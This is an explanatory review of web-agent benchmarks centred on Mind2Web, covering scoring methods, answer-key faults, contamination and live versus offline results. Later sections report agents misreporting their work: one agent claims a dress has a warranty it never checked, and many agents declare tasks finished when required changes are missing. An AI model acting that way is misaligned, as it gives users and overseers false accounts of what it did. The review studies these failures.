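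1. The type head chooses the kind of action from eleven possibilities, which include clicking, typing, selecting and scrolling.
2. The target head chooses one of the numbered boxes.
3. The argument head chooses one of the listed texts, or a special entry, WRITE, which means that the model has to write the text itself.

The target head works as follows, where u is a summary of the whole prompt and B and Q are tables of numbers adjusted in training:

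```
v_m  = average hidden state of the image patches that box m touches
s_m  = (B v_m) · (Q u) / sqrt(512)
p_m  = exp(s_m) / sum of exp(s_k) over all boxes k that allow the action
```

The dot product is large when a box's content fits what the prompt calls for, and the last line turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the head scores all the boxes together, it could directly compare the pick-up and return date buttons on the rental page.

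The agent then multiplies the probabilities of the chosen type, box and text to measure its confidence. Suppose the type head gives 0.95 to a click and the target head gives 0.70 to the pick-up date button. A click needs no text, so the confidence is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. The agent clicks the button at once if the threshold is 0.5, but if it is 0.9, the agent ignores the heads and the model writes the action as usual. Gan and colleagues call this combination of heads and model a cascade.

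The Qwen3-VL models were first trained on about 213,000 steps, of which only 7,320 came from Mind2Web and the rest from four other collections of web tasks. The models were then frozen while the heads, which add about 0.1% to the number of parameters, were trained. "Generator" in the table refers to the trained model writing its own actions. The scores leave out steps whose target can't be shown.

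| System | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, generator | 46.2% | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| 4B, heads only | 39.7% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| 4B, cascade at 0.5 | 47.6% | 44.0% | 44.6% |
| 8B, generator | 50.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| 8B, heads only | 41.7% | 41.2% | 41.7% |
| 8B, cascade at 0.5 | 50.2% | 46.3% | 48.2% |

Used alone, the heads are less accurate than the generator, but using them only when their confidence passes a threshold improves results on unfamiliar websites. For the 4B model, the heads passed the threshold on 37% of the cross-website steps. They were right on 68.6% of those steps, while the generator would have been right on 60.3%. The generator was right on only 29.4% of the remaining steps, so the confidence value separates easy steps from hard ones fairly well, and an agent could use it to decide when to ask its user.

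A breakdown by operation shows where the gain comes from. It covers the 4B model on the cross-website split.

| Operation | Steps | Generator | Cascade at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLICK | 781 | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| TYPE | 120 | 24.2% | 33.3% |
| SELECT | 72 | 14.8% | 39.8% |

Nearly all of the 3-point improvement came from the 192 steps that need a value, a fifth of the total, while scores on clicks hardly changed. To select an option, the generator has to find the menu among the boxes, work out which entries in the long list of texts belong to it, and copy one of them exactly. The argument head, by contrast, scores only the options of the menu that the target head has chosen. For typing, the argument head can point to words from the goal, so it can't misspell a city or add "NY" to it.

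The 14.8% is unusually low even for this model, which got 32.2% of the menu selections right on the cross-task split and 33.7% on the cross-domain split. One site with awkward menus could be responsible, since the 72 steps came from a handful of websites. But typing and selecting were harder than clicking on every split, and this barely shows in the overall score because four out of five steps are clicks.

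The 8B generator also lost less than Flan-T5-XL on unfamiliar websites. It dropped 6 points on new websites and 2 in new domains, while Flan-T5-XL dropped 13 and 12. The main reason is probably that the generator's training data came from many more websites.

With the missing steps counted as failures and the rates averaged by task, the 8B generator scored 49.3%, 45.0% and 45.6%. Its cross-website score rose slightly from 44.5%. The additional failures alone would have lowered that score to 42.5%, so averaging by task evidently raised it by more than 2 points.

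Gan and colleagues also list scores of 60.4%, 54.6% and 56.6% for Aguvis 7B, a model that works only from screenshots and outputs a position on the screen instead of a box. It scores higher than all their systems, though it isn't restricted to a list of candidates. Their own agents had an easier task in one respect, because they were given only part of the page, and that part always contained the target if the target could be shown.

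Speed is the other reason to use the heads. On the simplified websites of MiniWoB++, the 4B cascade took 0.168 seconds per step instead of 0.234, but completed 52.5% of tasks instead of 53.3%. Training the heads and the generator together improved the heads but worsened the generator, whose scores on the three Mind2Web splits fell by 2 to 5 points.

### Training on near misses

Two similar date buttons are harder to tell apart than a date button and a footer link. The original ranker learned from wrong elements drawn at random, but *WEPO* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) trained the larger model on wrong elements close to the right one.

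The method measures the distance between two elements in the DOM tree by adding up the steps from each one to the nearest container they share. If the pick-up and return date buttons were both two levels below the same part of the form, their distance would be 4. A footer link might share only the outermost container with the pick-up button and be 15 or 20 steps away. For each recorded action, the method picks three wrong elements from among the closest.

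Training uses direct preference optimization, a technique that developers otherwise use to teach chatbots which of two answers people prefer. Here the preferred answer is the recorded action, and the other is the same kind of action on a wrong element:

```
change(a) = log( probability of a now / probability of a before training )
loss      = -log σ( 0.95 × [ change(right action) - change(wrong action) ] )
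```

The function σ is the sigmoid that the ranker also uses. At the start, neither probability has changed, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of clicking the pick-up button and halves that of clicking the return button, the loss falls to 0.24. Measuring changes against the original probabilities helps keep the model from drifting too far from its original predictions. No one has to label the pairs, because every element other than the recorded one and its equivalents can serve as a wrong answer.

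At test time the model receives a page cut down to the original ranker's top 50 elements and writes the operation and the element's id, without a tournament. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Gemma (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They report improvements of 20.0% over MindAct, 13.8% over WebAgent, whose language model was designed for HTML, and 5.3% over CogAgent, which uses screenshots. MindAct's best scores average 43.5% over the three splits. If the 20.0% is a gain in percentage points over such an average, the new method scores about 63.5%, well above any other text-only result discussed here.

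The near misses can't account for all of that lead, since Llama 3 is a newer and larger model than Flan-T5. Liu and colleagues say their method significantly outperforms ordinary fine-tuning of the same models, which is a more informative comparison.

On the same reading, CogAgent would score about 58%. Zheng and colleagues measured 13% to 18% for CogAgent without fine-tuning on Mind2Web. The set-ups differed, but the 40-point gap suggests that a model's score on this test depends heavily on whether it was trained for it.

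Liu and colleagues leave out element accuracy and task success, saying that both rise and fall with step success. In the Inspect Evals results, however, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-3.5 on element accuracy but lower on step success.

### Lessons from earlier attempts

A model can also learn without any change to its parameters, if a program stores advice from earlier attempts and adds it to later prompts. The risk is that a model misjudges its own attempt and stores the mistake as advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* describes a procedure called Execute-Distill-Verify that is meant to prevent this:

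1. Two different language models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, each with a note on when it applies.
3. The first two models check every lesson separately, and the program stores only those that both approve.

After this, the collection of lessons stays fixed, and a single model receives the relevant ones with each question. In the Mind2Web tests, MiniMax-M2.1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, chose among ten candidates and a "None" option. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of collecting lessons.

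| Source of lessons | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 29.1% | 31.5% |
| One attempt, judged by the same model | 34.9% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| Four attempts by one model, compared | 39.6% | 34.5% | 36.8% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 43.2% | 36.6% | 39.6% |

More of the gain came from comparing several attempts than from involving other models. Task success rose much less, from 3.57% to 4.76% on the cross-task split, which would be an increase from 9 to 12 of 252 tasks.

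The split names are misleading here because the models collected their lessons on the same tasks that MiniMax-M2.1 later had to solve. The websites in the "cross-website" split, for example, are no longer new. The 8-point gains show that the agent does better on tasks it has tried before, which is useful for someone who books the same kind of trip every month. These gains can't be compared with the scores of models that attempt the test tasks for the first time.

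The researchers did test new tasks on a different benchmark, τ²-bench, in which agents handle customer service requests. Lessons from one half of the tasks raised success on the other half from 76.4% to 85.1%, compared with 86.6% on repeated tasks, so most of the benefit carried over. But lessons from the same tasks could be unusually valuable on Mind2Web, because the action history in the question for step 3 reveals the right answers to steps 1 and 2. The procedure doesn't use the answer key directly, but if the practice attempts included this history, the stored lessons could still contain some of the answers.

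In the first row, MiniMax-M2.1 without lessons scored slightly lower on the cross-task split than GPT-4 had three years before, also with ten candidates. MiniMax-M2.1 performed capably on the study's other tests, so its failure to beat GPT-4 here supports the suspicion that the shortlist and the question format lower the scores of models that haven't trained on them.

### Test answers on the open web

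The password on the original test files protects them only if no one publishes the same data elsewhere. Voxel51's *mind2web multimodal test domain* is an open copy of the cross-domain split on Hugging Face, with about 4,000 steps and screenshots. Each record includes the goal, the current action and the full sequence of actions for the task. Inspect Evals also downloads its data from Hugging Face automatically. A company that collects web text for training could therefore pick up the answers accidentally.

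GPT-4's scores from 2023 can't reflect memorized recordings, because OpenAI released the model before the dataset came out. For later models, MiniMax-M2.1's low scores are some evidence against memorization, since a model that had memorized the recordings should do better than 34%. A useful further test would be to give a model the goal without the page and ask for the next recorded action. A high success rate would be hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the answers.

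Large models have probably read pages from many of the websites in Mind2Web, which include some of the most popular in the United States, and this problem has no remedy. A website counts as "unseen" if it is missing from Mind2Web's training tasks, even if a model has already read its pages.

### Which scores can be compared

The table gives step success rates in the order cross-task, cross-website, cross-domain. "Prompt only" means the model had no training on Mind2Web, though its prompt may have included worked examples.

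| Source | Model | Input | Candidates | Training | Sample | Step success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Flan-T5-XL | HTML | 50 | 1,009 tasks | All tasks | 52.0 / 38.9 / 39.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | Flan-T5-XL | HTML | 50 | 1,009 tasks | 50 tasks per split | 47.9 / 33.3 / 34.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | HTML | 10 | Prompt only | Same 50 tasks | 36.2 / 30.1 / 26.4 |
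| *AgentBench* | GPT-4 | HTML | 10 | Prompt only | 177 tasks, split unclear | 29.0 |
| Inspect Evals | GPT-4 | HTML | Original ranking, number not given | Prompt only | 177 tasks | 41.7 / – / – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Flan-T5-XL | HTML | 50 | 1,009 tasks | All tasks with screenshots | 53.5 / 41.1 / 38.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4V, text options | Screenshot and HTML | 50 | Prompt only | All tasks with screenshots | 40.2 / 32.4 / 36.8 |
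| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4V, text options | Screenshot and HTML | 50 | Prompt only | 30 tasks per split | 39.1 / 32.7 / 42.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4V, numbered boxes | Screenshot | 50 | Prompt only | Same 30 tasks | 20.3 / 13.9 / 23.7 |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B, generator | Screenshot and text list | Up to 64, target included | 213,000 steps, 7,320 from Mind2Web | All steps with screenshots | 49.3 / 45.0 / 45.6 |
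| Gan and colleagues, quoting earlier work | Aguvis 7B | Screenshot | No fixed list | Large screenshot collections | Tasks with screenshots | 60.4 / 54.6 / 56.6 |
| *Beyond Self-Reflection* | MiniMax-M2.1 | HTML | 10 | Prompt only | All tasks | 34.2 / 29.1 / 31.5 |
| *Beyond Self-Reflection* | MiniMax-M2.1 with lessons | HTML | 10 | Lessons from the test tasks | All tasks | 43.2 / 36.6 / 39.6 |

The two 30-task rows for GPT-4V differ only in how elements are named, and the two rows for MiniMax-M2.1 differ only in the lessons. Flan-T5-XL and GPT-4 can reasonably be compared on the same 50 tasks, allowing for GPT-4's shorter shortlist. Flan-T5-XL and GPT-4V can also reasonably be compared on all tasks with screenshots, though they differ in input and question format as well as in training.

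The two full-split rows for Flan-T5-XL differ by at most about 2 points, so switching from the original tasks to those with screenshots seems to change scores little. This makes it somewhat safer to compare rows across the two versions. A 10-point difference between Aguvis and the Qwen3-VL generator is too large to come from the choice of tasks, but it could still come from the training data or the absence of a candidate list.

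GPT-4's three scores on the cross-task split, or on a split that is unclear, range from 29% to 42%, which is wider than the gap between many of the models. The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is MiniMax-M2.1, but its score with ten candidates is a poor guide to how a leading model would score with the whole page and a single question.

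## Where agents fail, and which failures belong to the answer key

A step success rate shows how often a model fails, but not why. A model that doesn't select the pick-up date button on the rental page may have misread the request, or it may have planned the right click and then picked the wrong element. It may also have chosen a different action that would have led to the same minivan. In that case the fault is in the answer key, the recorded actions that the scoring program treats as the only correct ones.

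Röder, Juneja and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*. They measured accuracy after each stage of SeeAct, the agent that first describes an action and then matches it to an element. They tested six models from 2024 on a sample of 90 Mind2Web tasks with 490 recorded actions.

### GPT-4o, stage by stage

This version of SeeAct divides the original ranker's 50 candidates among four sections of the page and handles each section separately:

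1. The model looks at a screenshot of the section, lists up to five elements that may matter and describes the next action in words. It can also answer that the section needs no action.
2. The model matches its description to one of the section's candidates and gives the operation and value, or it answers None.
3. If several sections have produced an answer, either a simple rule takes the first one or a model compares them and picks one.

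GPT-4o did best of the six. The second column shows results for a variant in which the model gets a lettered list of the candidates before it plans.

| Measure | Standard version | With lettered list |
|---|---|---|
| Target among the elements the model listed | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| Target chosen in the plan | 70.2% | 79.7% |
| Element, operation and value right after grounding | 62.9% | 69.6% |
| Final answer, first-answer rule | 48.8% | 31.8% |
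| Final answer, chosen by a model | 54.3% | 51.0% |
| Answers other than None, per step | 1.93 | 3.29 |

Each percentage is best read as the share of steps that are right at that stage. The stages can't each have been scored only on the steps that survived the one before, because the share still right after grounding would then be 74.4% × 70.2% × 62.9%, or 33%, and no final score could be higher. The two final scores are 239 and 266 of all 490 actions, or about 49% and 54%. No whole number out of 490 gives the first three figures exactly, so they seem to be based on a slightly different set of steps.

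The definition of the first measure is also unclear. The paper's main text defines it as the share of steps where the target was among the candidates given to the model, while the appendix describes a check of the elements that the model itself listed. The appendix is probably right, because all six models used the same ranker but their scores on this measure range from 61% to 74%.

On this reading, the largest loss comes at the start, where GPT-4o left the target out of its five elements on a quarter of the steps. The final choice lost another 14 points under the first-answer rule and 9 points when a model chose. Röder and colleagues therefore name planning and selection as the two bottlenecks.

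The 7-point drop between planning and grounding is less certain. The researchers used a small trained classifier to decide whether a free description referred to the target, and it was right on 86% of 100 test pairs. With the lettered list, they could also compare letters directly. The classifier's planning scores were 2 to 8 points higher than the direct ones for all six models. GPT-4o scored 79.7% with the classifier and 72.8% with direct comparison. An error of that size could account for the whole drop.

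All six models lost accuracy in a similar pattern, which Röder and colleagues take as a sign that the difficulty lies in web navigation itself. But the models were also tested with the same ranker, procedure and answer key, and a key that counts valid actions as wrong would lower every model's planning score in much the same way.

### More right answers and more rivals

The lettered list helped every model identify the target, raising accuracy after grounding by 5 to 12 points. The final score, with a model making the choice, rose for three of the six models and fell for the other three, including GPT-4o.

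This happens because the model receives each section of the page separately. Suppose the date button is in the section with the search form. The model should answer None for the header, the advertisements and the footer, but its input for those sections doesn't show that the form exists elsewhere. Without a list of candidates, it may describe an element that isn't among them, and the grounding stage then turns the description into None. With a list, it tends to choose the best available option, such as a "Reservations" link in the header.

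In the variant with the list, the six models gave answers for an average of 3.91 of five sections, compared with about 2.5 of four in the standard version. Only one section holds the target, so on average at least 2.9 of the other four produced a wrong answer. This wrong acceptance rate of nearly three in four is far above the 5% to 30% assumed earlier to illustrate MindAct's tournament. The sections have about ten candidates each instead of five, but the result suggests that the assumed rates were too low. GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem, choosing None too often.

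Choosing among the surviving answers becomes harder as their number grows. Accuracy averaged 73.1% with two options, 66.9% with three and 56.0% with four. Random choice would give 50%, 33% and 25%, so the models had more wrong answers to reject but were no worse at comparing. The steps with four surviving answers were presumably also harder, since a confusing page produces more plausible answers. For GPT-4o, accuracy fell most under the first-answer rule, because when there are more wrong answers, one of them often comes before the right one.

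The way the researchers divided the page also affected the results. In a preliminary test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using five sections instead of four lowered the standard version's final score from 36.3% to 29.8% but raised the list variant's from 26.7% to 32.7%. A failure that depends this much on where the program divides the page comes more from the agent's design than from the model. Agents that show the model all elements together and ask for a single id have no final selection stage, so they can't fail at it.

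### Errors sorted by hand

Röder and colleagues also sorted the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro made on the cross-website split, using five types. They give the sample as 168, but that is the number of actions in their part of the split. The percentages exactly fit a total of 79 errors. In the table, only the "booking" buttons come from the paper. The other examples are invented to show what each type could look like on a booking site.

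| Type of error | Share | Errors | Example from a booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable action, but not the recorded one | 39.2% | 31 | The model opens a page about minivans, while the worker started with the search form. |
| Filters used differently or in another order | 11.4% | 9 | The model ticks "Automatic" before "Minivan", while the worker did the opposite. |
| Faulty reasoning | 21.5% | 17 | The model sets the pick-up date to April 8, when the van is due back. |
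| Elements that look alike | 20.3% | 16 | Several buttons read "booking", and their shortened HTML is identical. |
| Fault in the recorded data | 7.6% | 6 | The recorded action adds a child seat that the request doesn't mention. |

By this count, 46 of the 79 errors come from the answer key, made up of 40 errors of the first two types and six labelling faults. The remaining 33, or 42%, would be failures of the agent.

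The sample of 79 errors is too small to settle whether the first two types make up more than half of the errors, since the margin of error is about 11 points either way. It also covers only one model, Gemini, on one split. If these were all of Gemini's errors on the 168 actions, it would have gotten 53% of the actions right, but its final score over all splits was never above 43%. The 79 errors are therefore probably a selection, and Röder and colleagues don't explain how they chose them.

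When the look-alike elements are identical "booking" buttons, the model lacks the information to choose, and a wrong guess would book the wrong thing. In other cases, the two elements do the same job. Röder and colleagues describe a price filter in which a checkbox and the link beside it have the same effect, but only one counts as correct. They also report that Mind2Web's criteria reject a click on an element that contains the target. This is true only for containers further up the tree, because the rule by Deng and colleagues accepts the nearest clickable container.

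### The objection to a single recorded path

Ianta and Stroulia object that Mind2Web requires an agent to perform a task exactly as the worker did and counts any deviation as a failure, even if it would achieve the goal.

In a task from a later test, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*) ask agents to book the cheapest cabin in Chicago with a pool for three guests from April 15 to 19. Their reference solution searches for Chicago, filters by cabin and then by pool, sorts by price, opens the first listing and books it. The two filters and the sorting can be done in any of six orders that all lead to the same list, but a single recording contains only one.

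Suppose Mind2Web contained this task, and a faultless agent had no preference among the three actions. It would match the recording with probability 1/3 at the first of these steps. The next page shows the recorded action already done, so the probability is 1/2 at the second step and 1 at the third. On average the agent would match 1.8 of the three steps, and it would match all three one time in six. Its step success would fall moderately, but its success rate on the whole task would be at most 17%, even though it never makes a mistake.

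Real agents probably lose less, because people and models both tend to follow the order of the request and so will often make the same choices. Even so, a small rate of harmless disagreement greatly lowers the score on whole tasks. If a perfect agent chose a different valid action on one step in ten, it would be credited with completing only 48% of seven-step tasks.

The objection depends on the alternative actions being "valid", which nobody can check on a saved page because it doesn't show where they would have led. Röder and colleagues count using the search bar instead of the filters as reasonable, but this often fails on live shopping sites. Agents in *DeepShop* (2025) repeatedly typed filtering and sorting conditions into the search box, although the sites offered these functions only through separate controls. *GTA* (2026), a set of long web tasks, also reports that agents overuse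 search boxes and get irrelevant or overly broad results. Some of the 31 "reasonable" actions may therefore have led to failure.

Ticking two filter boxes in a different order is harmless, but leaving one out is an error. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 57.7% of the failures it examined from OpenAI's agent Operator on live websites were errors in filtering and sorting. Operator often overlooked numbers and dates in the request or entered the wrong range. A category named "filter usage and order" can mix these errors with harmless differences in order.

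### Adding alternatives to the key

Röder and colleagues repaired part of the answer key automatically. At each step, a program also accepts the target of another step in the same task if that element is on the current page and the order doesn't matter. On the rental page, a model could then choose the date button before the location field, as long as the worker used both at some point.

This raised scores by up to 8.3%. The hand-sorted errors suggest that a complete repair would do more. If the 40 errors of the first two types all came from the 168 actions, accepting them would raise Gemini's score on those actions by 24 percentage points. The repair mainly handles differences in the order of actions. It can't add an action the worker never took, such as opening the page about minivans or clicking the link beside the recorded checkbox.

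A scorer that accepts reordered steps can give too much credit. Suppose the worker entered the location and then the date. A model that chooses the date button at the first step is marked correct. The next question shows the location already filled in, so the model chooses the date button again and is marked correct again, without ever choosing the location field. To prevent this, the scorer would have to track which steps the model has already used, which fits poorly with a test that supplies the correct history every time.

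People have put more work into the answer keys for other tests. *OpenCUA* (2025) includes an offline test of 100 computer tasks for which people wrote several valid actions at each step. For *ElderBench* (2026), a test with phone apps, people recorded several routes through the same task, and a program combined the routes into one graph by merging matching screens. An agent succeeds if its actions lead through the graph to the final state, so it can start on one person's route and finish on another's. Both methods still reject a good route that nobody thought of.

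Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, measured how much such corrections change scores on another test with phone apps. They first accepted any tap inside the target's rectangle, rather than only taps very close to the recorded point, which raised the success rates of five models by 7 to 12 percentage points. Mind2Web never had this problem because its models choose elements, not points. Leung and colleagues then corrected the tasks themselves, which added another 3 to 6 points. Wrong labels were more than four times as common as steps with several valid actions, the opposite of what Röder and colleagues found. One label gave a left swipe as the correct action, although the search results the user wanted were already on the screen.

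However, Leung and colleagues looked for faults only in tasks that three strong models had all failed. A review like this finds labels that made scores too low but not those that made them too high, so the corrected scores may be somewhat inflated.

### What a fixed key is good for

The same results also give a reason to leave a faulty key alone. If its faults lower all models' scores about equally, they don't change the ranking. Leung and colleagues scored five models before and after the corrections, and four kept the same order relative to one another. The fifth, their own model, moved from third place to second, but they had trained it on samples from the corrected data.

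A fixed key also gives the same model the same score every time. *Guides That Cause Actions* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on decision heads, built an offline test from 541 tasks that agents had completed on working copies of websites. Scoring a model takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. In the group's earlier live tests, the same commercial agent had scored up to 20 points apart on two installations of one benchmark. Tests that vary this much can't show whether a change in training adds two points.

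Live tests also cost more. One run of 300 tasks cost between $166 and $689 for most of the stronger agents in *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026). But its scoring can recognise a correct but unexpected solution. One program checks the website's database and the final answer, and another looks for patterns in the agent's actions. If neither finds the requirement met, a language model reads the record of the run and decides.

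The offline test by Gan and colleagues also has labeling errors. They used simple text comparisons to find suspicious labels and had three language models review 465 of them. The reviewers changed 225, found no matching marked element for 128, confirmed 54 and could not agree on 58. These were the worst cases, not a random sample, and most of the errors came from a program that had guessed the element from a click's position. Mind2Web's recording tool stored the element directly, so this error should be rarer there.

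One experiment helps separate planning errors from execution errors. A model with 9 billion parameters wrote a one-sentence instruction for the current step, then chose the action, and was right on 42.2% of steps. Accuracy rose to 68.4% when the researchers supplied the correct instruction and fell to 5.5% when they supplied one from a different step.

Gan and colleagues attribute the gain of 26 points to better instructions. But the correct instruction also specifies which of several valid actions is in the answer key, so some of the gain may come from steps where the model would otherwise have chosen a valid action that the key doesn't contain. The failures on the remaining 32% of steps are more informative. The model was given the correct next action and still chose the wrong element or value, unless the label itself was wrong. Those errors can't be explained by the model taking a different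 valid route, and a fixed key detects them with little effort.

The test is much less reliable for comparing models trained on similar recordings with models that weren't. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 26% without any training for it, although they almost always answered in the required format. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters reached 43%. Gan and colleagues don't conclude from this that the small model is more capable. Training on recordings teaches a model how the recorded routes usually go, including choices that don't affect the outcome. This could also explain part of fine-tuned models' lead on Mind2Web.

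### Where newer agents first go wrong

Chung and colleagues built WebStep to study failures without requiring agents to follow one path. It has ten artificial websites and 1,800 tasks. Each site records what the agent does in meaningful terms, such as "opened listing 11" or "set the filter to cabin". Each task has exactly one right item, often surrounded by distractors that look the same in the list and whose differences appear only on their own pages. For example, a distractor might have the right price and location but no pool.

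| Agent | Right item found | Task completed once found | Task success | Success on the accommodation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara (7B) | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% | 31.1% |
| GUI-Owl (8B) | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% | 11.7% |
| UI-TARS (7B) | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5 (122B) | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% | 53.9% |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 87.2% |

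Unlike the figures for SeeAct, these can be multiplied to get the success rate, because the second column counts only tasks in which the agent had found the right item. For Claude, 91.0% × 93.7% gives 85.3%. Finding the item was the harder part for nearly every agent. UI-TARS was an exception on the accommodation site, where it found the right listing in 51% of tasks but completed only 17% of those.

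To find the first wrong step, Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task and looked for the last situation they shared. When the runs diverged before either had tried to finish, the failed run had most often opened the wrong item (33% to 79% of these cases, depending on the agent). Fara and UI-TARS also went wrong by starting another search (30%), and GUI-Owl by setting a filter (31%).

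These figures need some care because the method, like a single-path key, can count a harmless action as a mistake. It attributes the failure to the action where two runs diverge, even if the real mistake came later. Opening a wrong listing is often part of a sensible comparison, and even the reference solutions open up to two distractors before the right item, so some of the wrong items that agents opened were probably harmless.

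Other failed runs diverged from successful ones by finishing too early. In most of these cases, the agent had skipped opening an item or moving to another page. UI-TARS, asked for a dress with a two-year warranty, opened one dress and put it in the cart. It stated that the dress had the warranty, though it had never scrolled down to the specifications. Agents also finished too late. When OpenAI's agent continued past the point where a successful run had ended, it mostly kept opening items and searching.

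Even WebStep needed a correction to its scoring. Fara had to book the cheapest condo with a pool in Seattle. It found the condo and reached the "Confirm and pay" page, then stopped because its developers had trained it not to enter payment details. Chung and colleagues count this as a success, although a strict scorer would mark it as a failure, and they apply the same rule to all the success rates they report. Mind2Web would mark the corresponding step wrong because the recorded answer is a click on the final button.

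### Which of the 2024 failures remain

The models that Röder and colleagues tested are now old, and several of their failures came from the test procedure. An agent that sees the whole page no longer produces rival answers from separate sections, and reasonable alternatives aren't counted as errors when a test checks the result instead of the steps. On WebArena-Pro, whose scoring allows for unexpected solutions, the best agents of late 2026 still complete only 62.3% of tasks. The highest score in travel is 57.7%, or 15 of 26 tasks. An inflexible answer key is unlikely to explain most of those failures.

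Agents still confuse similar elements. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on ordinary and altered versions of seven websites. They tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which received the page as text. Adding decoys, misleading messages or labels misaligned with their fields lowered success by 14 to 35 percentage points. The strongest agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost the most. People lost 13 points on such tasks at the first attempt. In WebStep, whose pages are less contrived, Claude's rate of finding the right item fell from 99% to 90% when the number of distractors rose from one to three, and Qwen3.5's fell from 78% to 51%.

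Faulty reasoning persists too. For *OpenWebRL* (2026), researchers sorted 100 failed runs on live websites by hand. Blocked or broken pages, which can't occur on snapshots, caused 51 of the failures. Of the other 49, 27 came from errors in reasoning or knowledge, 13 from clicking or missing the wrong control, and 9 from faults in the task or its scoring. Röder and colleagues' sample, without its 40 reasonable alternatives and filter differences, has 17, 16 and 6 cases in the same categories, out of 39. The proportions are broadly similar, given that the agents, the websites and the people doing the sorting were all different.

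Yin and colleagues found that in 75% of the failed runs on altered websites, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. This was the most common failure they found, and it has no equivalent in the 2025 list. Sometimes the page had displayed a false "Saved" message, and the agent hadn't checked. *GTA* reports early stopping in 40 of 100 failed tasks. Mind2Web can't reveal this failure because it doesn't require a model to decide whether the task is finished.

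## Whether the offline score predicts success on live websites

To book the Brooklyn minivan on a live website, an agent needs several abilities that Mind2Web doesn't test. It has to notice and go back if it opens the return calendar by mistake, and close any cookie notice that covers the form. It has to find the date field even if the site has moved it since the page was recorded. It also has to decide when it has finished, and should first check that the summary shows a minivan from April 5 to April 8. Some models that do well offline will therefore fail live. Others will do better live than their offline scores suggest, because any route that works will complete the booking, while the offline score only counts the route in the answer key.

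### The same agents on snapshots and live websites

In early 2024, Zheng and colleagues ran the same systems on snapshots and on live websites. They used 90 Mind2Web tasks, 30 from each split, and built a tool that carries out a model's answers in a real browser. A person watched every run to stop the agent from placing orders or taking other harmful actions, and judged whether it had completed the task. The researchers left out tasks that need a login, updated dates that had passed, and replaced tasks that no longer worked because a website had changed.

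| System | Steps right, snapshots | Tasks with no wrong step | Tasks with at most one wrong step | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 44.5% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, HTML only | 29.7% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, text options | 37.9% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, elements matched by hand | 63.0% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The first column averages the step success rates of the three splits. For Flan-T5-XL it covers all the test tasks, not just the 90.

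Every system completed more tasks live than under the strict offline rule. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to tasks that can be completed in more than one way. A live agent can also correct its mistakes. In one of their examples, GPT-4V identified a wrongly formatted phone number and described how to fix it.

Flan-T5-XL gained much less than SeeAct from the move to live websites. On snapshots, it got more steps right than SeeAct with text options, and it completed twice as many tasks when one wrong step was allowed. But it completed only 8 of the 90 tasks live, compared with 34 for SeeAct. A mistake that counts as one wrong step offline can end a live run, and a small model trained on rehearsed recordings has few examples of recovery to learn from. Flan-T5-XL also completed four fewer live tasks than GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance.

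The three systems that were not trained on Mind2Web rank in the same order offline and live. This is weak evidence, since two of them use the same model to plan. Still, the offline score seems more useful for comparing models with similar training than for comparing a model trained on the recordings with one that is only prompted.

### Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge

Ninety tasks are too few to track progress, and *An Illusion of Progress?* found that 47% of the 650 original tasks it checked were invalid or had an outdated recorded route. The paper introduces a new live test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites: 167 original tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones. The test excludes websites with strong protection against bots, an obstacle agents would face on the real web.

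Each Online-Mind2Web run starts on a given website, and the agent may not use Google. A simple program that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager, an older live test on which some developers reported success rates near 90%. The same program solved 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

At least two people graded each run, and a third settled disagreements. Four of the six agents succeeded on about 30% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded on 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator on 61.3%. On tasks that take a person up to five steps, Claude succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%. The average success rate across all six agents was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks of six to ten steps than on these shorter tasks, and another 15.4 points lower on tasks of more than ten steps.

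Human grading is slow, so the researchers also developed an automatic judge, WebJudge. For the minivan it would work like this:

1. A language model lists the requirements in the request: a minivan, Brooklyn, April 5 to April 8 and a renter aged 22.
2. It describes each screenshot from the run, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It compares the requirements with these screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

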